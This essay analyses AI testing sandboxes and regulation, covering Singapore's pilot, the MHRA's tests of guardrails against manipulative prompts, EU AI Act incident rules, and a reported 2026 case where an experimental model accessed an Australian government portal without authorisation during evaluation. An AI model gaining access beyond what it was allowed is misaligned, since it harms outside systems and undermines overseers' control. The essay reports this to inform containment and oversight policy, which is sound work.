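Standard benchmarks were of little use for most of these applications. Testers used them in only five of the 17 cases, mainly for general risks such as toxic content, because public question sets cannot test whether a bank's chatbot gets that bank's rules right. Testers had to make their own test cases, and in 13 of the 17 cases they had major difficulty finding or generating suitable ones. For an anti-money-laundering assistant, for example, the testing firm Resaro altered 100 ordinary queries by removing values and inserting wrong numbers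 and faulty logic.

### A hospital and an airport

Changi General Hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends how to monitor each patient afterwards. The tester, SoftServe, started with the hospital's historical records, which somebody first had to annotate with the correct answers. The obvious test was to compare the application's final output with an expert's answer and have a language model score the summary.

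A summary can score well despite a serious error. The AI Verify Foundation points out that a standard scoring prompt may give every key claim equal weight, even though a wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report would make the whole summary unacceptable. A summary with 19 of 20 facts right would score 95%, but if the wrong fact were the number of polyps, the patient might have the next examination years too late.

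SoftServe therefore added two checks inside the application. The first compared the facts that the application had extracted with an expert's list. The second ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation they implied. Ordinary scripts did both comparisons, so SoftServe relied less on a language model to evaluate the output. If a recommendation is wrong, these checks help to show whether the application extracted the wrong facts from the report or misapplied the guideline. However, they take more work. The second check also requires a guideline with fixed rules, which doesn't exist for tasks such as comforting a grieving customer.

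PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI tested Changi Airport's chatbot, Ask Max. PRISM Eval used its own software to make thousands of attempts to draw out harmful answers in six areas of content safety. Guardrails AI simulated ordinary travellers. It worked with the airport's staff to define a set of typical users, then had a language model write large numbers of questions those users might ask. It checked the answers for invented facts, toxic content and unnecessary refusals.

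The airport needed to test for both harmful answers and false refusals, because a chatbot that refuses every question would withstand all of PRISM Eval's attacks but be useless to travellers. It measured false refusals as the share of refused questions that were within the chatbot's remit and answerable from its documents. This is another false alarm rate, which developers have little reason to measure if a regulator asks only about harmful answers.

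We can't tell from either case what failed in the product, because the organisers never asked how many polyps the hospital's application miscounted or how many attacks succeeded at the airport. The airport's two testers also looked for different things, so even their full results could not show which method misses less. To compare the methods, the organisers would have had to ask both firms to look for the same faults, preferably including some planted ones.

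### Why the testers needed experts

Of the pilot's 17 cases, 13 or 14 used a language model to assess results, and about as many used human reviewers (the table and the text of the AI Verify Foundation's report differ by one on both counts). A language model can read thousands of answers overnight, but someone has to check that it judges them correctly. PwC, one of the testers, warned that a judge model may be biased if it is from the same family as the model it judges, although PwC had not seen this in its own assessments.

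EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports the organisers as saying that human experts were needed at every stage, to decide which risks were worth testing and how to measure them, annotate the test data, check the automated judges and interpret the results.

Many testing tools offer a score for "faithfulness", or how closely an answer sticks to its source. Some versions measure whether the source supports the answer, and others only whether the source contradicts it. If a hospital chatbot tells a patient that a glass of wine is fine, and the leaflet it draws on doesn't mention alcohol, the answer fails the first version and passes the second. A software engineer choosing from a menu might not know which version the hospital needs, though a doctor would see it at once.

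This makes testing slower and more expensive than marketing materials suggest. Many of the cases took the two teams a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. The AI Verify Foundation found that people accept in theory that experts should be involved early, but underestimate how much of the experts' time this takes. An authority planning a trial of a new test method should budget for that time, since a method that looks cheap may depend on a week of unpaid work by a consultant.

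Most testers also used only a few hundred cases, though two ran tens or even hundreds of thousands. Finding no failures in 300 independent cases supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Specialists can also underestimate how many prompts a test needs. To have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that happens 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts. In an article included in the report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance. He is right that nobody can test everything by brute force, but a regulator who adopted his number would be far too confident in the results.

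### From pilot to sandbox

The organisers turned the pilot into a permanent sandbox on 7 July 2025. Each pair of deployer and tester now has up to three months to finish testing and write a case study. The AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* reports a total of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies by May 2026. The newest group had 13 pairs, so the total seems to include the pilot's 17 applications. The new applications included a legal research tool, a voicebot for training medical students and a chatbot that gives children emotional support.

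Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox is advisory and very light-touch, and the AI Verify Foundation says it does not cover regulatory approval. Under the sandbox's rules (IMDA and AI Verify Foundation, 2025), test results stay confidential between deployer and tester. No regulator sees them unless the deployer or tester asks for this and the regulator agrees. Other Singapore regulators may observe, but participants can keep them out.

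These terms probably explain why so many companies joined. A bank is more willing to let outsiders attack its chatbot if its supervisor isn't watching. But the terms also mean a method can go through the sandbox repeatedly without any authority learning how often it missed something.

The sandbox is meant to influence approval indirectly, through standards. IMDA has already used the pilot's lessons in voluntary guidelines, which covered four risks at first and now cover five. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* also includes advice on how much testing is enough and which scores are good enough. An obvious next step is to use the lessons in ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed international standard for assessing the quality of AI systems that answer text prompts with text. The standard's drafters can learn from the sandbox which tests are practical and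 what they cost, but they can't learn which tests catch the most faults unless participants release their results.

On 18 May 2026 Singapore also announced a programme to accredit AI testing firms. Accreditation can show buyers that a firm is competent, independent and consistent. It does not make the firm's test an approved method, because a competent firm can still apply a poor test consistently.

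### The AI Airlock

The *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), published by the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), covers four case studies from a pilot that ended in March 2025. For the second phase, which ran until March 2026, the MHRA chose seven of 51 applicants, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Four of the seven took part only in workshops, where experts discussed what should happen in hypothetical scenarios, and the other three also ran tests.

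The best evidence comes from a trial of two safeguards by TORTUS, a company whose software transcribes medical consultations and drafts the clinical notes. The clinician must review each draft before it goes into the patient's record. The danger is that the language model adds something nobody said.

One safeguard, called the Shell, compares each piece of the draft with the transcript and any background the clinician typed in, and removes or rewrites anything that neither supports. The other, the Context Guardrail, screens the typed background for instructions the software should not follow, such as a request for a diagnosis and treatment plan.

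TORTUS tested every combination of the two safeguards on the same consultations. For the simulated part, it used 100 consultations and added its own prompt to each to push the software beyond its purpose. For the real part, it built a "shadow" version that processed real consultations in the background while clinicians kept using the normal product. The shadow version stored no patient data, and no one received its notes.

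The company reported two main outcomes. One was the share of text in a note that neither the transcript nor the typed background supports. The other was the share of notes with at least one unsupported statement that might influence a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. A language model, GPT-5.2, identified these statements. The table gives the results from the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), with the company's precision scores converted into shares of unsupported text.

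| Safeguards switched on | Unsupported text, simulated | Unsupported text, real | Notes with a risky statement, simulated | Notes with a risky statement, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.0% | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 1.6% | 2.9% | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 0.3% | 1.0% | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 0.2% | 1.1% | 10% | 20% |

In real consultations, the Shell cut the share of notes with a risky statement by more than half. It also removed most of the unsupported text in both settings, but it was less effective in real consultations. About a seventh of that text remained in the simulations (0.3% out of 2.1%), compared with about a third in real consultations (1.0% out of 3.0%). By this rough estimate, its miss rate more than doubled, so the MHRA's description of it as consistently effective in both settings is true but generous.

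The simulated consultations came mostly from public collections of conversations that actors, students or medical experts had acted out or written. Real consultations are messier, with people interrupting each other and perhaps a child crying. An authority that had approved the Shell based on the simulated results would have expected it to perform about twice as well as it did.

### What to make of the guardrail

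The Context Guardrail reduced risky statements in the simulations but had no significant effect in real use. The company's statistical test used the share of risky text in each note, which hardly changed, although the proportion of notes containing risky text fell from 39% to 30%. Adding the guardrail when the Shell was already on made no significant difference either.

The MHRA concludes that developers who rely on synthetic or adversarial tests may prepare for conditions that rarely occur and miss the variety of conditions that do. This is a fair warning about routine errors, but it is less convincing for a safeguard against misuse. Clinicians typed in any background in only 15% of the real consultations, and hardly any of them seem to have been trying to manipulate the software. The real-world test shows that the guardrail is rarely needed at present and does little damage, but it can't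 measure how many attacks the guardrail would miss.

The simulated test can't settle this either, because TORTUS wrote the attacks itself. A stricter trial would have measured how often outsiders could get past the guardrail in a week. TORTUS still deserves credit for publishing a disappointing result about its own safeguard, which few of the firms in these trials have done.

### Four gaps in the TORTUS trial

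The Shell and the company's main measure both check for text that the sources don't support. If both make the same mistake about a sentence, it counts as a success. Both also rely on the transcript being correct. If the speech recognition turns "CT" into "C tea", as one workshop participant feared, a note that repeats the error counts as supported. Independent clinicians could have caught both problems by listening to a sample of the consultations, although storing recordings of patients raises its own difficulties.

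TORTUS also did not report what the Shell wrongly removes. A safeguard that deleted half the note would score very well on removing unsupported text, but it might also delete the patient's penicillin allergy. The company's software calculates how much of the relevant content a note keeps, but the study left this measure out, so we have something like a miss rate but no false alarm rate.

The results also don't show how many of the risky statements were dangerous. The language model could flag any statement that might plausibly affect care. One flagged statement said the doctor had advised the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse, when the doctor had not. That error could matter in a lawsuit, but it is less serious than a wrong dose. The 20% figure would be much more informative if clinicians had graded a few hundred flagged statements by severity.

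The last gap is that the trial compared the software with and without its safeguards, but not with notes that clinicians write themselves. Some experts advising the MHRA thought that automated transcription should make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee such accuracy themselves. The software's rate of unsupported text, 1.1%, may therefore be worse than that of doctors' own notes, or much better.

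The remaining errors could still affect many notes. In one week, TORTUS sampled 53,681 consultations from its live service for a different part of the study. If a fifth of those notes contained a risky statement, that would be more than 10,000 notes, and the main protection would be clinicians reading the drafts. People at the MHRA's workshops expected clinicians to read less carefully as they came to trust the product, which is likely if 99% of what they read is right.

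### Trying out ways to measure

Another Airlock project came closer to trialling a test method. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has a tool that summarises the notes from a patient's hospital stay. NHS England wanted to know whether automated measures would show what changes when the supplier replaces the tool's language model.

In its main method, clinicians write questions that a good summary should answer, such as which medicines the patient was taking. A language model answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary. Software then scores how closely the two answers match in meaning. A score above 0.7 counts as strong agreement, and a score below 0.4 sends the case to a human because information may have been lost or invented.

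This sensibly uses the experts' time once, on the questions, instead of on every summary. But it can miss a dangerous fabrication in a summary if none of the questions covers it. The team tested on synthetic notes and measured separately how well the notes support the summary and how complete the summary is. It concluded that automated measures can detect change, but clinicians need to calibrate them. The MHRA adds that using a language model as a judge is not enough on its own.

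The pass mark was set less carefully. NHS England expected the new model to improve on some measures, and if none got significantly worse, it would take that as evidence that nothing else had suffered. It would have been safer to set a limit in advance on how much worse a measure could get. The plan also included a light review by clinicians, which might catch problems the statistics missed.

Two projects on software that reads tissue samples raised the problem that the human readings used to judge the software may be wrong. In a workshop, experts considered a case in which Octopath, a cancer tool, found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. The extra cells would count as false alarms if the pathologists were assumed to be right, but a chemical stain that marks dividing cells suggested that many of them were real. The MHRA presents the numbers as an illustration, not a validated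 result.

The other project, PANProfiler, suggested reporting how often a tool gives a definite answer. This is a good idea because a tool that gives no answer on the hardest third of samples will look more accurate on the rest, and the laboratory will still have to test that third by hand.

An outside firm, Woodnewton, evaluated the second phase through interviews, surveys and observation. Participants liked the programme and its management, but many wanted it to produce clearer guidance. Technical experts thought six months of engagement was too short and suggested six to 12 months for testing. These findings do not show whether the safeguards worked.

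The MHRA helped to shape the questions and advised on methods, but the participants did all the testing and analysis. The agency has since announced a third phase with longer-term testing, for which it has three years of funding. Paying an independent laboratory to repeat even one of the company trials would be a good use of some of that money.

### Banks in London and Hong Kong

Financial regulators have moved from testing products in general to testing AI. In the UK, the FCA's AI Live Testing, developed in 2025, helps firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers. The firm tests its product and discusses with the FCA how to test it as they go. This could teach the FCA a lot about which measures banks find practical, but the FCA does not appear to have published miss rates for any test method or safeguard so far.

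The Hong Kong Monetary Authority opened its generative AI sandbox for banks in 2024. Early projects were largely about products and internal tools. The second round, announced in 2025, put more emphasis on using AI to defend against AI, including detecting deepfakes (faked images, voices or videos of real people). A deepfake detector is a safeguard very similar to the bank's phone-camera check.

The authority doesn't appear to have published the detectors' miss rates either. A single miss rate would mean little unless readers knew who made the fakes, when they were made, and whether the bank tested the detector on a clean video file or a customer's shaky call, since compression can hide the traces that a detector relies on. A useful report would give the miss rate for each type of fake, the number of honest customers the detector stopped, and the results on fakes made with tools that the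 detector's developers had never seen.

### Why capital raised says nothing about safety

The best research on what sandboxes achieve is about fundraising. Economists writing for the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, studied firms in the FCA's original sandbox. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the economists could compare firms that had already entered with similar firms that had not. Entry was associated with an increase of about 15% in the capital a firm raised and a 50% higher probability of raising any.

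This is stronger evidence than a count of participants that later launched a product, because it accounts for what would have happened without the sandbox. The FCA may still have picked firms that investors would have liked anyway, but the staggered entry makes this less likely to explain the whole difference. The economists' explanation is also plausible. Investors know little about a young financial firm, and a regulator's close review reduces their uncertainty.

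Investors care about a firm's future profits, but a safeguard's failures often hurt other people. For example, one firm might sell banks an identity check that misses 1% of forgeries but makes honest customers repeat the photo three times, while another sells one that misses 5% but takes ten seconds. Banks may well prefer the second because more customers finish signing up, and investors will then favor it too. The people whose names are on the fraudulent accounts have no say in that choice. If the same lax setting makes a check convenient and lets forgers through, investors could even end up funding the worse safeguard because of its laxness.

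Serious losses would eventually reach the bank and then the firm that sold the check, so the market does respond to safety. But it responds slowly, and only to failures that somebody traces back to the product. Tracing a failure to a test method takes even more steps, because a patient harmed by a chatbot would have to discover that a particular test had wrongly passed it.

The design is still worth copying. A regulator with more qualified applicants than places could admit some this year and the rest next year, and meanwhile compare the two groups on the outcome that matters, which is how much fraud gets past their checks. Fraud takes time to surface, so the comparison would have to run longer than most sandboxes do.

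### Volunteers and missing failures

Every participant in these trials volunteered, and a firm with a bad safeguard has little reason to show it to a regulator. The organisers then chose among the volunteers. The MHRA picked seven of 51 applicants for the regulatory questions they raised, and Singapore looks for applications that would teach it something new. These are reasonable ways to learn about unfamiliar problems, but they don't produce a typical sample. If the Shell leaves a third of unsupported text in place, we can't conclude that safeguards in other note-taking products do about as well, and they may do much worse.

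These trials also published no comparison between a new safeguard and an approved method on the same cases. Most of the firms had no approved method to compare with, which is partly why regulators opened the sandboxes. But the trials could have used ordinary human work for comparison instead. TORTUS could have compared its notes with doctors' own, and the Singapore testers could have given some of their cases to the employees whose work the applications were meant to speed up.

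Outside testers are more independent than developers, but not fully independent. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation introduces testers to developers, who then choose each other through commercial discussions. Testers join partly to find customers, and one that embarrasses its client in a published case study may find fewer of them. The confidentiality rules mean that testers don't have to decide whether to publish such findings.

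Unpublished failures are the most serious problem, because they can make a weak method look good. Suppose 30 firms each try an equally poor safeguard, each trial has a 20% chance of producing a flattering result by luck, and firms publish only flattering results. On average, readers will see six successful trials and no failures. Each of the six reports may be honest, but readers would need to know about the other 24 trials to see that the safeguards don't work.

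Firms are understandably secretive, since a detailed account of how an attack got past a bank's chatbot would help the next attacker. Several of the Singapore testers were also reluctant to reveal their own techniques. But with 30 applications tested, the Singapore organisers have enough cases to start publishing combined totals without naming anyone: how many applications each type of test was used on, how many faults it found, and how many of those the deployer already knew about.

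## Reporting, stopping a trial, and moving to approval

Singapore's organisers can take their time reporting combined totals, because nobody's permission to use a method depends on those totals. An authority that has let a bank replace its employees with software needs to learn of problems sooner. If forgers find a weakness in the second month of a one-year trial, even a thorough report at the end of the year comes ten months too late.

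### What each report is for

Routine reports arrive on fixed dates, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In the bank's trial, a monthly report would give how many customers the software identified, how many planted forgeries it missed, how many honest customers it stopped, and any changes to the software. The authority can then decide whether to continue the trial as planned, expand it, shrink it or change it.

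An incident report is filed as soon as something serious happens, such as a forger emptying an account, often before anyone knows the cause. The authority uses it to decide whether to stop the trial and whom to warn. The final report covers the whole trial, including the runs that went badly, and informs the decision on approval.

A regulator needs procedures for reporting, stopping a trial, and moving to approval. If a firm waits until its next monthly report to disclose a serious failure, customers stay exposed to it. An authority that decides on approval by counting incident reports will favour methods whose failures are hard to notice.

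Routine reports are most useful if the sandbox plan fixes in advance which result will stop the trial. Suppose the bank gives the software 100 fresh planted forgeries a month, the software missed 2% in the laboratory, and the plan suspends the trial if it misses six or more in a month. If the miss rate is still 2%, the chance of an unnecessary suspension is about 1.6% in any one month and 9% over six months. If the miss rate has risen to 8%, the rule has an 82% chance of catching this in the first month. A limit of four misses would catch it more often, but it would also stop 60% of perfectly good trials within six months. (These figures assume that the forgeries are independent of each other.)

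Drug trials often leave the decision to stop to an independent committee, which sees the results while the company does not. A sandbox could do the same, so that the authority doesn't have to rely on the company's own interpretation of a bad month and an official can't end the trial by overreacting to a few misses.

### Serious incidents during real-world testing

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that is testing a high-risk AI system on real people outside a sandbox must report to the market surveillance authority only when something goes wrong or the test ends. The authority may also demand information and inspect the test on its own initiative.

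These duties still apply after the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 60(7) of the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still requires a company to report any serious incident in accordance with Article 73. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

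Article 73, as adopted in 2024, sets these deadlines:

- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- ten days if someone has died;
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

The reporting deadlines run from the moment the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. These deadlines are maximums, and the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It may send an incomplete report first.

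Suppose a university is testing a cheating detector, and the software flags every student who uses a screen reader. The university disqualifies three blind students before anyone spots the pattern. This may well breach laws against discrimination, so the company would have 15 days to report it. If the university notices on Monday and tells the company on Friday, the company could already have lost four of those days. Its agreement with the university should require the university to call the same day it notices a problem.

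Article 60(7) also requires the company to take immediate steps to reduce the harm or, if it can't, to suspend or end the test. But until the company has informed the authority, Article 73 forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. Developers tend to want to fix a fault right away, which may destroy the evidence. The safest order is to stop the test, keep an exact copy of the system, inform the authority and then repair the fault. The company must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system once a test has ended.

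Inside a sandbox, the authority and the participant themselves agree on the terms of any real-world testing. A careful authority will write at least the same deadlines into the sandbox plan.

The Omnibus also added Article 60a, which lets member states set up frameworks for testing AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft. The company and the authority must agree on a testing plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. The duties to report incidents and outcomes also apply. But these frameworks do not have to include Article 60's condition that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions, presumably because some actions, such as an emergency stop on a motorway, cannot be reversed. Prompt incident reports therefore matter more, because the authority cannot undo an accident and can only act to prevent another.

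### Who can stop a test

Under Article 57(11), an authority that finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in a sandbox must make sure the participant reduces it. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the testing or the firm's participation, and must inform the AI Office if it does.

Under this wording, the authority may need weeks to establish that no mitigation is possible. It should not let the trial continue in the meantime, at least when a new safeguard has replaced the approved one. A plan can prevent this by requiring the participant to return to the approved method as soon as a serious doubt arises and to keep using it until the authority is satisfied.

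For real-world testing, Article 76 of the Act as adopted in 2024 gives the market surveillance authority more options. If the authority learns of a serious incident, or has other grounds for thinking the company has broken the conditions, it can suspend the test, end it, or require the company to change it. The information can come from anyone, so a blind student who was disqualified could write to the authority directly. The authority must give reasons for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it.

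The company can also stop the test itself. Article 60(8) then requires it to notify the authority and report the final outcomes. But the article sets no deadline and doesn't define an outcome, so a company could comply with two paragraphs that mention only favourable results. The Commission can set the detailed contents of testing plans, so it could require each plan to list the figures the company will report at the end, including the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the number of people who withdrew.

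### When the clock starts

Every reporting deadline needs an event that starts it, and the choice of event can matter more than the number of days. A 2026 incident illustrates this well because officials and journalists have reconstructed its dates in detail. An American company's experimental model entered an Australian government portal during internal training and evaluation. The AI Act did not govern the incident, which was not a real-world test under the Act.

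OpenAI had asked the model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model gained unauthorised access to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

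Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of documents that the government tabled in parliament. The model entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The company notified the government on 10 September, 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after learning of it.

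The table applies the AI Act's general limit of 15 days to three possible starting events, purely as an illustration.

| Event that starts the clock | Date | Deadline after 15 days | Notice on 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model enters the portal | 19 June | 4 July | 68 days late |
| The developer records the incident | 12 August at the latest | 27 August | At least 14 days late |
| The government confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 30 September | 20 days early |

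The same email is more than two months late or nearly three weeks early, depending on the starting event.

Article 73 starts the clock when the developer becomes aware of an incident. This seems fairest, since nobody can report what they don't know, but it also gives developers a reason not to look. OpenAI began its review only after an earlier incident in July, and a company that never reviewed its records would never have become aware of anything. A regulator can address this by also setting a deadline for reviewing records. If the developer had to review the records of each run within seven days and report within 15 days of the review, the latest date for the Medicare notice would have been 11 July.

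The report also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, uses for security tips from the public. Staff check it once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email. A sandbox plan can avoid most of this delay by including a phone number that someone answers at night.

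Prompt reports are bound to contain mistakes. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But the statement reproduced by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The difference matters to the agency, which may have to replace every credential the model could have seen. If a regulator punishes every mistake, firms will report later. It should instead require firms to correct a report as soon as they learn it was wrong.

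OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and accepted that it should have handled its response better. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the access. His question is fair, because the agency would not have depended on the company's email if it had detected the intrusion in June.

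On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, AI companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the review only asks officials to consider a time limit for reporting, creates no duty and gives no start date. When Australia writes the rule, it will still need to specify which event triggers immediate reporting.

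Even in a test that the AI Act covered, a model that read a server's internal files but no medical records might not have caused a "serious incident" as the Act defines it, since nobody died or fell ill and no critical infrastructure stopped working. A plan for testing a capable model should therefore require a report of any contact with a system outside the test, however harmless it looks, so that the authority learns of a containment failure before it hurts anyone.

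### Keeping the test from doing harm

The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that developers' evaluations also reached other outside systems in 2026. This kind of harm fits awkwardly within sandbox law, which mostly protects customers and people who have agreed to take part. Services Australia was neither, so it had no chance to refuse consent or withdraw.

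A test therefore needs containment, meaning technical barriers that keep the AI system from affecting anything outside the agreed environment. Before the test starts, someone outside the team running it should try to break these barriers. If a task needs information from the web, the testers can often supply a saved copy. For example, a model can show that it can read a table of published statistics on skin medicines without connecting to a live government server.

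Containment makes a test less realistic, and a model may behave differently in a sealed environment. Some questions can only be answered with a live connection. For these, the authority can allow specific connections for a fixed time, after the owners of the connected systems have agreed.

The plan should also name a person who can stop the test. The AI Act already requires qualified overseers with the authority to do their work during real-world testing, but if the plan names only "the safety team", each member may assume another is watching. The named person needs a deputy, a live view of what the system is doing and a way to shut it off that doesn't depend on the system itself. They must also be allowed to stop the test without asking a manager whose launch date depends on the results. A practice shutdown in the first week would show whether these arrangements work.

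The company has a reason to be careful because it is liable for damage, but a public agency may find it hard to calculate the cost of several weeks of investigation by its security staff. The parties can agree in advance who pays for such work.

### What an exit report is worth

When a firm leaves an EU sandbox, Article 57(7) requires the authority to give it an exit report and, if the firm asks, written proof of the activities it completed successfully.

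These documents help with conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Depending on the system, this check is done by the provider or by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the documents "positively into account" and use them to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent.

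The instruction to take exit reports "positively" into account is odd, because a report can contain bad news. Suppose a medical chatbot handled adults' questions well in a sandbox, but the trial included no children. A notified body in a hurry might take a favourable report as evidence about the whole product. The authority should therefore state prominently what it did not test, which version it examined and who chose the cases.

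An exit report is less useful for a new test method. It may describe a laboratory's test questions and the chatbot's score, but no notified body has to accept the same questions from the next company.

Providers can also limit who sees an exit report. Under Article 57(8), the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board can see it only if the provider agrees, and it can be published only if both the provider and the authority agree. A company whose trial went badly can therefore keep the report from the bodies that are supposed to learn from it.

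Annual reports partly make up for this. Article 57(16) requires each national authority to report to the AI Office and the Board on its sandbox's progress and results, including best practices, incidents and lessons, and to publish the report or a summary online. An authority can use the report to warn others that a type of test missed many faults, without naming the company. But the first report isn't due until a year after the sandbox is set up. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, wouldn't have to report until 2 August 2028, when the last of the postponed duties for high-risk systems take effect. A report published then would be too late to help companies prepare for those duties.

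### Four ways for a trial to end

A trial of a new method can end in approval, an extension, a permanent change to the rule, or refusal. If the permission expires before the authority decides, the result is the same as a refusal, but without reasons. The authority should therefore schedule its decision some months before the permission expires, and the evidence has to be ready before that decision.

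Approval can be narrower than the firm hoped. The authority might accept the bank's software for ordinary customers but not for high-risk ones, for passports but not for driving licences, and only in the version tested in the trial. Such limits are usually better than refusal, because the public gets the benefit where there is evidence for it. They also show the firm what to test next.

An extension makes sense if more time will answer a question that the first period could not. Suppose a trial needs 1,540 attacks but has managed only 900 because the testing laboratory was short of staff. Extending it to run the other 640 is reasonable. But if the trial ran all 1,540 and the software narrowly failed, a fresh trial of the same size would need a stricter threshold. With two attempts at the original threshold, a method worse by the full margin would have an almost 5% chance of passing by luck,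 up from 2.5%.

Extensions also make it harder for the authority to refuse approval. After three years, the bank may have moved its 40 checkers to other jobs and ended the lease on their office. Refusal would then stop the bank from opening accounts for months, so the authority will feel pressure to approve regardless of the evidence. To keep refusal possible, the plan can require the bank to keep enough trained employees, or a contract with another firm that has them, until the decision.

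A permanent rule change goes further than approving one method. The UK government says it could ask Parliament for such a change after a successful sandbox. For example, Parliament could stop requiring an employee for identity checks and let banks use any automated check. But the trial would have tested only one company's software, and the new rule would also allow competitors' software, some of which may be much worse. A trial of one product can justify removing a ban on automation only if the new rule also sets a maximum miss rate and requires each new provider to show that its software meets that limit.

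When the authority refuses a method, it should give its reasons and the figures behind them. If it explains that the software missed 2% of forged passports but 11% of forged identity cards, instead of just calling it "not sufficiently secure", the firm can fix the problem and apply again, and other firms can check their own products for the same weakness. A refused method may still be useful alongside the approved one, where its misses do less harm.

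### Decisions already made

A method may fail after thousands of people have relied on it. The German banks wanted identity checks made during a trial to stay valid even if the method failed. One compromise is to require the bank to check those customers again without penalizing it.

This works because the bank can repeat the check, but repeating a check cannot fix every wrong decision. For example, a student whom a cheating detector wrongly flagged may already have lost a university place to someone else. Article 60's condition that decisions be reversible helps only if the reversal comes in time, so a test should not feed into decisions with an early, fixed deadline unless a person has confirmed them. When a sandbox participant reuses personal data under Article 59, the Act avoids this problem by forbidding any measure or decision affecting the people concerned.

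Misses and false alarms also need different remedies. The bank knows whose accounts it opened, but it may have no record of the honest customers it turned away. If the trial shows that the software rejected far too many people with dark skin, the bank can't invite them back unless it knows who they were. The plan should set how long the bank keeps such records, since people have a legitimate interest both in having their data deleted and in learning that the software rejected them unfairly.

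Cleaning up after a failed test method can be more expensive. Take the earlier example of 200 chatbots, 40 of them unsafe, and a test method that misses a quarter of the unsafe ones. If it raises no false alarms, 170 chatbots get a certificate, including ten unsafe ones. Because nobody knows which ten, all 170 would need to be tested again, which would cost €3.4 million at €20,000 each.

The authority can often narrow down which chatbots to recheck first by finding out why the method failed. If it missed only faults that appear in Polish, the authority can start with the chatbots that answer in Polish. This requires a record of which version of the method produced each certificate and what the certificate covered. In the meantime, the authority could suspend the certificates of chatbots that give medical advice and leave those that recommend films for later.

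It should also settle in advance who pays for any retests. Developers who used the method in good faith will object to paying twice, and the small laboratory that invented it could not pay the €3.4 million needed to retest all 170 chatbots. One solution is to mark certificates as provisional during the trial and charge a small levy on each to fund a possible retest. A levy of €2,000 would raise €340,000, enough to retest 17 chatbots, so it would work only if the authority could narrow the list. If it could not, there should have been far fewer provisional certificates.

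### How medicine approves a measuring tool

Drug regulators already have a direct way to approve a test method for a stated use, called qualification. A company or research group proposes a tool for measuring something in drug trials, such as how scarred a liver is, and the regulator decides whether to accept its results. The tool doesn't need a sandbox, and once qualified, it doesn't need approval again for each new drug.

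AIM-NASH is an AI tool that does this for liver biopsies. PathAI, an American company, developed it for trials of drugs against MASH (formerly NASH), a disease in which liver fat leads to inflammation and scarring. Pathologists look at a thin slice of liver under a microscope and score its fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring. Their scores determine who can join a trial and whether the drug seems to work, but pathologists often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier scores.

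When pathologists disagree like this, trials need more patients. Suppose a drug heals 30% of patients and a placebo heals 10%, but the pathologist misclassifies one in five patients, whether or not they have healed. The measured rates become 38% and 26%, so a real difference of 20 percentage points looks like 12. With the usual statistical settings, the trial then needs about 233 patients in each group instead of 59. A more accurate measuring tool could spare hundreds of people a biopsy and an unproven drug.

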